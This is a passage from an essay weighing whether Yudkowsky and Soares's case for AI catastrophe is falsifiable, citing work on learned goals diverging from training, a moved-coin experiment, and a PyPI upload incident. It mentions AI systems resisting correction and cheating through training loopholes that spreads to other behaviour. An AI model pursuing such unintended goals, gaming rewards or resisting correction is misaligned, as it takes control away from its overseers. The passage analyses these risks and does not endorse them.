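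Bensinger had already given that answer in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a system could learn a goal other than the one its training rewarded, and the later experiment with the moved coin produced an example. The revised account therefore made a successful prediction. It does less well on whether its conclusion weakened. Getting a machine to grasp what people value, one of the expected difficulties, proved easier than many had feared, but Yudkowsky and Soares are as certain of disaster as before.

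They justify this by arguing that success with weaker systems won't carry over, because people would get only one attempt with a system able to resist correction. They may be right, but then a good result such as the one in *Teaching Claude Why* can hardly count against their view, while a bad one such as the PyPI upload can count in its favour. To pass the last test, they would need to name a result on existing systems that would lower their estimate. For example, independent testers might find that cheating spread less and less to other behaviour across a series of increasingly capable models, each trained with known loopholes.
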